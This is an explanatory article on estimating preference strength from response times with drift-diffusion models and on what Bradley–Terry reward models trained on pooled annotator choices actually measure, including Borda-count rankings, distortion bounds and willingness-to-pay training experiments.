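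Each question has an indifference point, the value of a preference parameter, such as a discount rate, at which a person would find both options equally good. For example, if a delayed payment is worth its amount divided by 1 + *d* × days, where *d* is the discount rate, the indifference point for a choice between $25 now and $40 in 30 days is *d* = 0.02. In every dataset, people answered most slowly when a question's indifference point was close to their own parameter value, and faster as the distance grew.

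The first question for everyone in the first dataset was whether to accept a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. A person with a loss aversion of 1.6 would be indifferent, and 44 of the 61 people refused. Their choices alone could not distinguish people who narrowly refused from those who strongly disliked the gamble. But people who refused faster tended to be more loss averse in the experiment as a whole (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, faster acceptance went with lower loss aversion (correlation 0.41), although in such a small group this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1).

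A correlation of 0.43 is useful but modest. If the two measures are roughly normally distributed and we randomly choose two people who refused, the faster one would be more loss averse about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Konovalov and Krajbich then took the questions with the most extreme indifference points in the other three datasets, where most people gave the same answer. They kept only the people who gave that answer, so the choices couldn't be used to tell who felt more strongly. For the largest sets of such questions (between six and ten), the rank correlation between a person's median response time and their choice-based number was 0.50 for loss aversion, 0.59 for discounting, 0.50 for disliking having less and 0.84 for disliking having more. All four correlations were statistically significant, but they are imprecise because the groups had only 19 to 26 people. This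 is the most direct evidence that response times still carry information about strength of preference when everyone makes the same choices.

Response times can indicate which option someone prefers even when their choices are not observed. A single time shows how far the person is from indifference but not which option they prefer. A second question can settle this. Suppose two people each take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. The experimenter then raises the later payment to $50. If one person now answers in four seconds, the change has made the decision easier, so that person was probably already leaning towards waiting. If the other takes six seconds, they were probably leaning towards the immediate payment.

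Konovalov and Krajbich applied this idea to all the questions at once by fitting a drift-diffusion model to the response times. They first gave everyone the same boundary, non-decision time and conversion from utility to drift, then let all three vary between people. They also tried a simpler method, which was to take the slowest tenth of each person's choices and average the indifference points of those questions. Very slow responses occur almost only near indifference, although fast ones can occur at any strength of preference. The table shows how closely each set of estimates correlated with the choice-based numbers.

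| Preference | Shared boundary | Individual boundaries | Excluded from individual fits | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0.36 | 0.53 | 7 of 37 | 0.64 |
| Discounting | 0.57 | 0.63 | 16 of 39 | 0.71 |
| Disliking having less | 0.39 | 0.09 | 2 of 30 | 0.44 |
| Disliking having more | 0.52 | 0.74 | 2 of 30 | 0.56 |

Using individual boundaries raised three of the four correlations. However, some people's estimates reached the edge of the permitted range, and Konovalov and Krajbich had to exclude them, including 41% of the people in the discounting task. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from dropping the difficult cases. The fourth correlation almost disappeared. It was for disliking having less, where each person had answered only 48 relevant questions.

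The slowest-tenth method beat the shared-boundary model every time, even though it uses far less of the data. But its estimate is an average of indifference points, which can't lie outside the range the questions cover. People with extreme preferences therefore look more moderate than they are, which is a serious limitation for measuring intensity.

In two of the datasets, people saw every question twice, and they took longer over first choices that they later reversed. In the discounting task, the median time was 1.36 seconds for choices they reversed and 1.17 seconds for choices they repeated. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. The difference remained after controlling for the estimated gap in utility, so response times contain information about a particular decision that a person's other choices do not. The person may have been closer to indifference on that occasion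 than their average preference suggests.

All these comparisons use a benchmark inferred from choices with an assumed formula for utility. In the results, fast choices and consistent choices indicate much the same preferences, as one would expect if strength of preference caused both. But the results would look similar if both reflected how easy the options were to compare. Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the findings may not extend to slower, more complex decisions, because most of the decisions studied took only one to three seconds.

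When choices are available, it makes more sense to combine them with response times than to ignore them. Echenique and colleagues did this in another experiment on delayed payments. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices per person and the corresponding response times, then predicted 40 more choices with an average error rate of 6%. These predictions were better than those of a model fitted to choices alone, and adding response times also changed the estimated discount factors. The model's predictions of response times were less precise. About 95% of the times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, an unusually high share, which suggests that the model overstated how much a person's response times vary.

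## Response caution and other reasons why people answer slowly

Suppose two diners are choosing between curry and pasta. The first is cautious, with a boundary *b* of 2, and strongly prefers curry, with a drift *v* of 2. The second is hasty, with a boundary of 1, and indifferent, with a drift of 0. If the diffusion noise *s* is 1 for both, the drift-diffusion model gives the cautious diner a mean decision time of (2/2) × tanh(4) = 1.00 seconds. The mean for an indifferent person is *b*²/*s*², which is also 1.00 seconds for the hasty diner. An observer who knew only these times would wrongly conclude that the two diners' preferences were equally strong.

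An observer could catch the mistake by looking at their choices, because the cautious diner picks curry 99.97% of the time and the hasty diner picks it half the time. But caution also distorts inferences from choices, in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that both diners have a drift of 1, so their preferences are equally strong.

| Diner | Boundary | Chooses curry | Log-odds | Mean decision time |
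|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | 88% | 2 | 0.76 s |
| Cautious | 2 | 98% | 4 | 1.93 s |

The cautious diner waits for more evidence, which takes longer but makes it less likely that noise will determine the choice. The cautious diner therefore seems to care twice as much as the hasty one when judged by log-odds, but less when judged by response times. An observer who used the times and assumed a boundary of 2 for both would estimate a drift of 1 for the cautious diner and 2.6 for the hasty one.

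### Using choices and times together

Since the two errors go in opposite directions, an observer with both kinds of data can make them cancel. Echenique and colleagues' ratio of mean signed choice (+1 for *x*, −1 for *y*) to mean decision time, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also uses, equals *v*/*b*. Half the log-odds is *bv*/*s*². Multiplying the two removes the boundary:

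(*v*/*b*) × (*bv*/*s*²) = *v*²/*s*².

Dividing half the log-odds by *v*/*b* removes the drift instead and leaves *b*²/*s*².

Now take two people who both choose *x* 88% of the time, one in 0.76 seconds on average and the other in 3.05.

| Quantity | Faster person | Slower person |
|---|---|---|
| Half the log-odds | 1 | 1 |
| Mean signed choice | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 s | 3.05 s |
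| *v*/*b* | 1 | 0.25 |
| *v*²/*s*² | 1 | 0.25 |
| Drift, with *s* = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Boundary, with *s* = 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two people make identical choices, although the faster person's drift is twice as large. The slower person's greater caution offsets their weaker preference.

This comparison still depends on setting *s* to 1 for both people. Doubling the slower person's drift, boundary and noise, to 1, 4 and 2, would leave the choices and times the same. So the slower person could have the same drift as the faster one but twice the noise.

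Even if two people had equal noise, their drift would also depend on how quickly each turns a difference in utility into evidence. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) cites research linking higher drift to greater cognitive ability. A quick thinker with mild preferences could therefore have the same drift as a slower thinker with strong ones.

The calculation also assumes that the boundary stays constant while a person decides. If it falls, the observer needs the full pattern of choices at each response time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this pattern uniquely identifies the drift and the boundary.

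### How much caution differs between people

The distortion matters because people differ in how cautious they are. *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* (von Krause, Radev and colleagues, 2021) measured caution in a task in which people quickly sorted words into categories such as "me" and "others". Each person gave 600 answers in each of up to four sessions. Psychologists usually report caution as the distance between the two boundaries, which is 2*b*. Among 359 people in the first session, this distance averaged 2.04, with a standard deviation of 0.55 and a range from 1.21 to 4.79.

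These differences in caution are large enough to distort estimates of preference strength based on choices alone. For a given drift and noise, log-odds are proportional to the boundary, so a person one standard deviation above the average in caution would seem to have preferences 1.7 times as strong as a person one standard deviation below it. The most cautious participant would seem to have preferences four times as strong as the least cautious.

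People also kept roughly the same rank in caution. The correlation between any two sessions was 0.83 or higher, even when they were two years apart. *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model* (Lerche and Voss, 2016) reports correlations above 0.70 in three other tasks. However, von Krause and colleagues cite an eight-month study in which the correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, and they note that estimates from different tasks are sometimes only weakly related. Caution is probably a fairly stable habit within one kind of task, but a person who is careful when sorting words may not be equally careful when choosing dinner.

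Questions about feelings are a closer comparison to preferences than those tasks, which had correct answers. Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, studied 954 Americans aged 50 or over who answered short surveys on their phones up to six times a day for a week. The researchers estimated drift and caution once from five questions about negative moods, such as anger and loneliness, and again from three questions about stressful events. Across people, the two estimates of each measure correlated at between 0.66 and 0.77.

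Much of this did not show up in raw response times. More neurotic people had lower drift, which slowed their answers, and lower caution, which sped them up. The two effects nearly cancelled, so neuroticism had no significant relationship with response time.

### Age, instructions and practice

Older people tend to be more cautious. Theisen and colleagues combined 25 samples with 1,503 participants and found that older adults' boundaries were 0.73 standard deviations wider than younger adults'. If caution is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen older adult would be more cautious than a randomly chosen younger one about 70% of the time. There were signs of publication bias, so the true difference may not be quite this size. *Optimizing the Color Shapes Task for Ambulatory Assessment and Drift Diffusion Modeling* (Kim, Hakun and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.42 between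 age and caution in one version of a memory task that 68 adults did on their phones.

Caution may therefore partly explain why people aged 55 to 64 chose more consistently in the PRISM data on AI feedback.

Drift also changes with age, but whether it rises or falls depends on the task. In Theisen and colleagues' analysis, older adults had lower drift in perception and memory tasks but higher drift when deciding whether a string of letters was a word. A large vocabulary might help with the word task. It would be a mistake to interpret these results as differences in how much people care.

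Instructions to be fast or accurate consistently move the boundaries, but by different amounts for different people. Hedge, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues found in *Slow and steady?* that the size of a person's adjustment was moderately reliable and correlated across tasks. Telling every annotator to hurry may therefore leave some much more cautious than others.

Time limits can have surprisingly little effect on caution. When Kim and colleagues cut the limit from 10 seconds to 3, their estimate of caution fell by 0.04 in one version of the task and by 0.01 in the other, where the change was indistinguishable from zero. People have little reason to hurry if they would have finished before the limit anyway.

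Practice has a larger effect. In Schneider and colleagues' study, the typical time to answer a mood question fell from 6.4 seconds in the first survey to 4.1 seconds after 10 to 12 surveys. Caution eventually fell by about 0.8 standard deviations, and drift rose by about the same amount. An observer who used speed to measure strength of feeling would have concluded that people felt more strongly about every question as the week went on.

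Participants in *Optimal or not; depends on the task* were at first too cautious to maximise their rewards. By the second half of the experiment, their caution was about right on average, but as many people were too hasty as too cautious.

### Reading time, complexity, stakes and overall value

**Reading time** is a small problem in experiments with single words. In von Krause and colleagues' study, non-decision time averaged 0.43 seconds and ranged from 0.29 to 0.72. Reading time is a much larger problem when annotators compare two long answers from an AI system. If the slower person in the worked example also spends nine seconds reading, and the observer counts this as decision time, the estimated drift falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the estimated boundary rises from 2 to 4.

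The spread of response times can help here, because a fixed reading time lengthens every response equally and so leaves their standard deviation unchanged. A formula in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives decision times in the worked example a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds for the faster person and 2.34 seconds for the slower one. An observer could recover the same drifts from these figures instead of the means. But real answers vary in length, so reading also adds to the spread, and people may start to form a preference while still reading.

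**Complexity** slows people down even when they care a lot. Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of learning strategy on response time during complex value-based learning*, had students choose between coloured or patterned shapes that paid rewards with different probabilities. A student could remember how often each object paid, or work it out from the separate values of its features. Choices were faster when the first strategy fitted them better. Someone choosing between two familiar cereals can recall how much they like each one, while someone comparing two unfamiliar pension plans has to work out each one's value from its fees, risks and rules. This makes the pension choice slower, even though it may well matter more.

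**Stakes** can raise both drift and caution. Suppose a person has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 when choosing between two small prizes. If larger prizes double the utility difference, and therefore the drift, and the person also doubles the boundary to avoid a mistake, the mean decision time rises from 0.76 seconds to 1.00 and the log-odds of choosing the preferred prize rise from 2 to 8. The preference is twice as strong, but an observer would infer a weaker preference from the times alone and one four times as strong from the choices alone. Using both gives the right answer if the observer estimates a separate boundary for the larger prizes.

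There is little direct evidence on how much stakes change how cautiously people choose between things according to their preferences. In *Reward prospect affects strategic adjustments in stop signal task*, people responded to the prospect of a reward mainly by changing how fast they answered. But that task required them to cancel a movement when they saw a signal, which is quite different from choosing what they want.

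**Overall value** can also affect speed. People often choose faster between two things they like a lot than between two things they hardly care for, even when the gap in utility is the same. A traveller might decide quickly between two favourite cities and slowly between two dull ones. An observer who assumes that only the gap affects speed would overestimate the strength of the first preference relative to the second. Comparing pairs of similar overall value avoids this error but requires some idea of those values beforehand.

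### The reverse-inference problem

In psychology, reverse inference means reasoning backwards from a measurement to one of its possible causes. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly gave more money to a common pool, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that people also answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option. If the experimenter makes cooperation attractive, cooperative choices will tend to be fast, whether or not they are intuitive.

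They tested this with 175 students, who each decided how many of 40 units to contribute to a group of four. Every unit contributed paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and each student made one decision at each rate.

| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

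Fast deciders gave less than slow deciders when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. Because the same students made all three decisions, a stable difference in caution cannot explain why the pattern reversed.

Another experiment had 25 people choose between selfish and generous ways of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 for generous ones. But the questions favoured selfish choices, which people made 64% of the time, and the difference in speed disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues controlled for the estimated difference in utility between the options. They could also produce a difference in speed by selecting which questions to include. In a set of 216 choices between $25 now and a later payment, impatient and patient choices took about the same time. In a subset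 of 140 questions that made the immediate payment more attractive, impatient choices were significantly faster, by about a tenth of a second.

These results are good evidence that strength of preference affects response time. But the objection to inferring intuition from speed also applies to inferring strength of preference from speed. Krajbich and colleagues could rule out intuition as the explanation because they varied the options or estimated the options' utilities from choices. An observer with a single fast answer can do neither, so cannot tell whether the person has a strong preference, is hasty, or has answered many similar questions before.

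### Removing the effect of caution

**Baseline tasks.** A researcher could time each person on an easy comparison and subtract this from their time on a harder one. This removes anything that adds a fixed amount to both times, such as pressing a key, but not the effect of caution, because a more distant boundary lengthens hard decisions more than easy ones. Suppose two people both have a drift of 1 on the hard comparison and 2 on the easy one. The person with a boundary of 1 has mean times of 0.76 and 0.48 seconds, a difference of 0.28. The person with a boundary of 2 has mean times of 1.93 and 1.00 seconds, a difference of 0.93. The more cautious person's difference is over three times as large, although both people have the same drifts.

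Subtracting error rates in the same way gives the opposite result. The hasty person makes 10 percentage points more errors on the hard comparison than on the easy one, and the cautious person makes only 2 points more. If people differed only in caution, those with larger differences in time would have smaller differences in errors, whereas if they differed only in drift, those with larger differences in time would also have larger differences in errors. Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, examined 114 such effects in widely used psychological tasks. The average correlation between the time and error differences was 0.17, with a range from −0.45 to 0.78, as one would expect if people differ in both caution and drift. The correlation became more positive when the researchers emphasised speed, as the theory predicts,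 because this should make people more alike in caution.

A better use of a baseline is to estimate each person's boundary from questions with known answers, then use that estimate when analyzing their preferences. This works only if people are equally cautious in both settings, and the weak correlations between some tasks give some reason to doubt that they are.

If a person's boundary is the same for every pair of options, caution cannot change which pairs they answer more slowly.

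But caution also varies within a person. In Schneider and colleagues' surveys, only 39% of the variation in estimated caution came from stable differences between people. The rest was variation from one survey to the next. For example, people were less cautious while working. Some of this variation must be estimation error, though, because each estimate used only five answers. Putting the questions in random order stops practice and tiredness from systematically affecting some pairs more than others, but it doesn't correct for people taking more care over the pairs that matter most to them.

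The most direct remedy is to estimate each person's boundary along with their drifts, but this takes many answers. *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses*, a tutorial, suggests that 48 trials can be enough for a simple model and that 200 usually give good accuracy. More are needed if people guess on even 5% of trials. *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* reports that 100 trials are enough for fairly reliable estimates of drift and that reliability stops improving beyond 500.

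For the faster person in the worked example, 100 choices and their times would give a 95% margin of error of about 25% on the drift, and 400 would give about 12%. That is precise enough to distinguish a drift of 1 from 0.5, but not from 1.1. Some fitting methods also do badly with little data. In *Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model*, most methods had small errors, but with 50 trials one overestimated a distance of 2 between the boundaries by almost half a unit.

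Recording response times is still worthwhile, because estimates from choices alone can require even more data. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* simulated people learning which options give the most reward, then estimated how far they planned ahead. With 200 trials, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 using choices alone and 0.90 using response times as well. Even with 1,000 trials, the correlation using choices alone was only 0.82.

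Few people who compare AI answers provide this much data. The estimates of differences in consistency from PRISM used about 28 comparisons per person, fewer than even the tutorial's lower figure. Researchers need less data per person if they fit everyone's data together, as von Krause and colleagues did, which pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also makes unusually cautious people look more typical than they are, so their consistency may lead researchers to overestimate how strong their preferences are.

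## What a reward model trained on pooled choices measures

AI developers rarely have a hundred choices by one person between the same two answers. They usually have many annotators who each compare different pairs, and they fit one reward model to everyone's choices together. For each comparison, let *d* be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The training loss for that comparison is

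loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))],

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss depends on which answer won, and contains no term for how much the annotator cared.

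### Where the size of a score difference comes from

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, about 26,000 each. That is enough to estimate a score for every language model, as in the example of the three cities. In a typical training set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict an answer's score from its features. The score of one answer therefore depends on how annotators judged other answers.

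The size of a score difference depends partly on **similar pairs**. Suppose 100 pairs of answers differ mainly in that one answer names a source, and annotators choose that answer in 80 of them. If the network can't distinguish those 80 pairs from the other 20, the best-fitting difference is 1.39 for every pair, the same as for a traveller who picks Cardiff over Bangkok 80 times in 100. But a single annotator who would choose the same way every time could have made all these choices, strongly wanting a source in 80 cases and strongly disliking the clutter in the other 20. So the difference of 1.39 measures how well the features the network recognises predict the choice. If a larger network learned to recognise the 20 exceptions, its score differences would grow, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

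**Disagreement between annotators** can also produce differences in score. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator always makes the same choice between two answers, based on a shared score plus a personal bias, and that the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution across annotators. A score difference of 1.39 then means that four in five annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. A trivial improvement that everyone notices gets a large difference, while a question that splits annotators evenly gets a difference of zero, even if they feel strongly about it.

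When neither source supplies any exceptions, only **regularisation** (a penalty on large scores or an early end to training) keeps the difference in scores finite, as with one-sided choices.

None of these is one person's strength of preference, though they may be related to it. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on simulated choices and found that the score differences contained some information about the true utility differences, even when the simulated person always chose the better option. This is presumably because a network that gives similar options similar scores has to give very different options scores that are further apart. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that what such models learn about strength is indirect and can be weak.

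Fang and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model identifies a separate score for each option only if a chain of comparisons connects all the options. When a neural network scores options using shared features, this requirement is looser but still applies. If annotators compare poems only with poems and computer code only with code, a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a program does not show that the poem is better.

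### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that 60% of people favour answer A by 2 units of utility and 40% favour answer B by 5, that one unit means the same for everyone, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1. People in the larger group choose A 88% of the time, and people in the smaller group choose it 0.7% of the time. Overall, A's share is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.53.

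A reward model trained on these choices ranks A first. But the average utility difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, which favours B.

The table shows what happens if the smaller group's preference is weaker or stronger.

| Smaller group favours B by | Choices of A | Score of A minus B | Average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.12 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 53% | 0.11 | −18.8 |

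The scores hardly respond once the smaller group's choices have saturated.

More data would not help, because if everyone favoured A by 0.12 units, A's share would also be 53%, and single comparisons from anonymous people would look the same in both populations. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data when people choose without noise. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this result to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility differences, including the Bradley–Terry model.

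### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers, the trained scores rank them by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer is chosen over each of the others. Their theorem assumes that the model can give each answer any score and that all pairs appear equally often.

This is because predicted and actual wins must match, as they did for the three cities. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same opponents, so it must also have more actual wins.

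If people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings. A person's first choice gets the same credit whether they narrowly prefer it or desperately need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving those preferences less weight isn't always bad.

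The winning answer can even be one that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size each want summaries of a different length.

| Length | First group | Second group | Third group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so they get the highest score.

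The ranking also depends on which answers the developers sample, whereas average utility does not. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They then estimated the utilities of political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, a different sampling of the options could change the Borda ranking, and for 9% it could change the winner.

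Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except with some unusual distributions, the scores rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Opinions about the Pell Grant vary far more than opinions about most content, so it doesn't meet this condition.

The same problem arises when developers pool criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25% for the model trained on both. Harmful answers to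 such prompts are often very helpful, and a single score could not show that the two criteria conflicted.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the trained system achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and *β* is the log-odds that a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0.

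They prove that, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*)),

even with unlimited people. For a reward model whose system is free to give any answer, the distortion is at most the square of this.

| *β* | Choices of the best possible answer over the worst | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for a reward model |
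|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

When *β* is small, choice probabilities are nearly linear in utility differences, so counting wins is almost as good as adding up utilities. Counting wins becomes less accurate as strong preferences push choice probabilities close to 0 or 1, where further differences in utility barely change them.

The proof uses a population roughly like this one, with 100 answers and a *β* of 5. For 20% of people, one special answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. For the other 80%, the special answer is worth 0 and each of the rest is worth 0.1. The minority almost always choose the special answer over any other, while the majority reject it only 62% of the time because they barely care. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits about 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20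 and the others have 0.08, but the data don't show which answer is special.

In practice, training also penalises the system for departing from the original model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. The scores fit the most frequent comparisons at the expense of rare ones. If the original model almost never writes the answers that appear in most comparisons, the system has to choose among answers with poorly fitted scores. Nash learning, which compares whole systems by how often their answers win, keeps distortion to the unavoidable minimum in all the settings that Gölz and colleagues study.

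These are worst cases, and the losses may be much smaller in real populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Compared with Nash learning, the best fixed mix of coffees for the worst-off group would have raised that group's average rating by 28%. This loss is real but modest, and four coffees may be an easy case, since few people's wellbeing depends on which coffee they get.

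### The price of recovering the average

Developers could recover average utility if they knew more about who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues consider methods that train an AI system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If one person of every type judges each pair, a particular loss leads to the best average utility given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which everyone agrees.

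Suppose five people have the preferences in the pooling example, with three favouring A by 2 and two favouring B by 5. If they choose independently, the odds of all five choosing A rather than all five choosing B are the product of their individual odds. The log-odds therefore add up to 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, and dividing by five gives −0.8, exactly the average difference in utility. However, all five make the same choice only about once in 590 attempts.

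Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three types of people, because any direct loss that is right with unlimited data must discard every pair with a disagreement. Developers can avoid the trade-off by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more training and requires knowing each annotator's type. A less demanding but only approximate correction needs two comparisons from the same person to show how much people differ.

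In a test with real chatbot conversations and three simulated types of rater who cared only about length, an ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of pairs. Training on unanimous judgments raised this to 93.9%, a small improvement given that the simulation asked the three types repeatedly until they agreed. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find that estimates from pooled choices stop improving however much data they add, and propose using response times to correct them.

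### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about rankings applies even to a single developer, so an obstacle remains without pooling. If the developer's preferences over whole AI models meet standard conditions, the value of a model is the sum, over all questions, of the average score of its answers. Those preferences determine the scores, except that all the scores can be multiplied by the same positive number and a separate constant can be added to the scores for each question.

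The constants don't affect which model is best, because every model answers every question. The common factor doesn't affect it either. But the result does depend on how large the score differences on one question are compared with those on another, which rankings of answers to the same question can't determine. Multiplying the scores on all medical questions by 100 leaves each of those rankings unchanged, but may change which model is best. The Bradley–Terry model compares score differences across questions by using the noise in annotators' choices as a common unit. This works only if their choices are equally noisy on medical questions and on questions of style.

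Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. Five annotators read pairs of answers and stated the most they would spend to get the better one, though no money changed hands. They reported that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. The improvement was worth 6.34 in a pair where the better answer listed common data structures in programming and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. It was worth 0.13 in a pair where both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family".

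Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation to put everyone on one scale. This removes differences caused by wealth, but also any real differences in how much the annotators cared. Only one annotator judged each training pair, and the annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

They then trained one model to match the stated amounts and another on choices alone, with direct preference optimisation. The first model's mean squared error on held-out judgments was 56% lower. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error was measured against stated willingness to pay. A model that had learned how annotators tend to name amounts would do well whether or not those amounts reflected how much the annotators cared.

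Squared error also favors predictions close to the mean. Suppose the judgments have a variance of 1, and a model's predictions have the same mean and variance but are uncorrelated with them. The mean squared error is 2. A model that always predicts the mean has an error of 1, which is 50% lower, even though it doesn't distinguish between pairs. Training on squared error encourages predictions near the mean, while training on choices does not. The correlation between predictions and judgments would be a fairer comparison.

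The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the noise in judgments of the same pair is logistic. It makes no assumption about how utility differences vary from one pair to another, which depends on the pairs that developers put in the data set. A collection of nearly identical answers would produce a narrow distribution even if every choice followed the model perfectly. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the model is wrong because the stated amounts are more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails, but this doesn't test the assumption about noise. Testing that would take many judgments of each pair, and the training data has only one.

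The training experiments are more persuasive. In the first, two models differed on only three questions, so an annotator could judge each model as a whole. In 90% of 401 cases, training on stated amounts favoured the model the annotator preferred, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33% (ties counted as correct for both). This experiment checks both methods against a separate judgment about the trade-off that matters, although annotators who had just priced three improvements may have tried to be consistent with those prices.

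The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of a human. Training on its exact score differences produced a 50% higher average score than training on its choices. This confirms that knowing the true strength of preferences helps, but the experiment didn't test whether people can report it.

The third experiment trained a language model on the real judgments. The table shows how often each version favoured the answer that annotators preferred, and how often it beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

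| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both versions got about the same number of pairs right. The one trained on stated amounts did better on important pairs and worse on style, which is the trade one would hope for. The second row is partly circular because it relies on the annotators' amounts. The third row doesn't rely on them, and its gap is only 3 points. The results also depend on the penalty for straying from the original model. When it was a tenth as large, the gap on all pairs grew from half a point to 15 points.

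### When a ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that many uses need only a correct ranking. If an AI system writes ten answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the scores selects the same answer. They therefore propose judging reward models by whether they order answers correctly, and show that an ordinary classifier can learn to do so without the Bradley–Terry model. Training without a penalty for straying from the original model also uses only the ranking, because the best system would then always write the top-scoring answer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes.

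This is a good defence when annotators broadly share one ranking, as Sun and colleagues assume. It doesn't work for the pooling example, where the order itself is wrong when judged by average utility.

The size of a score difference matters again once the penalty is in place. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and *τ*, which sets the penalty, is 1. The trained system writes the better answer 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. An exaggerated difference on questions of style will therefore change the system's style more than it should. When the system can't improve on every question, exaggerated differences also determine which answers get worse.

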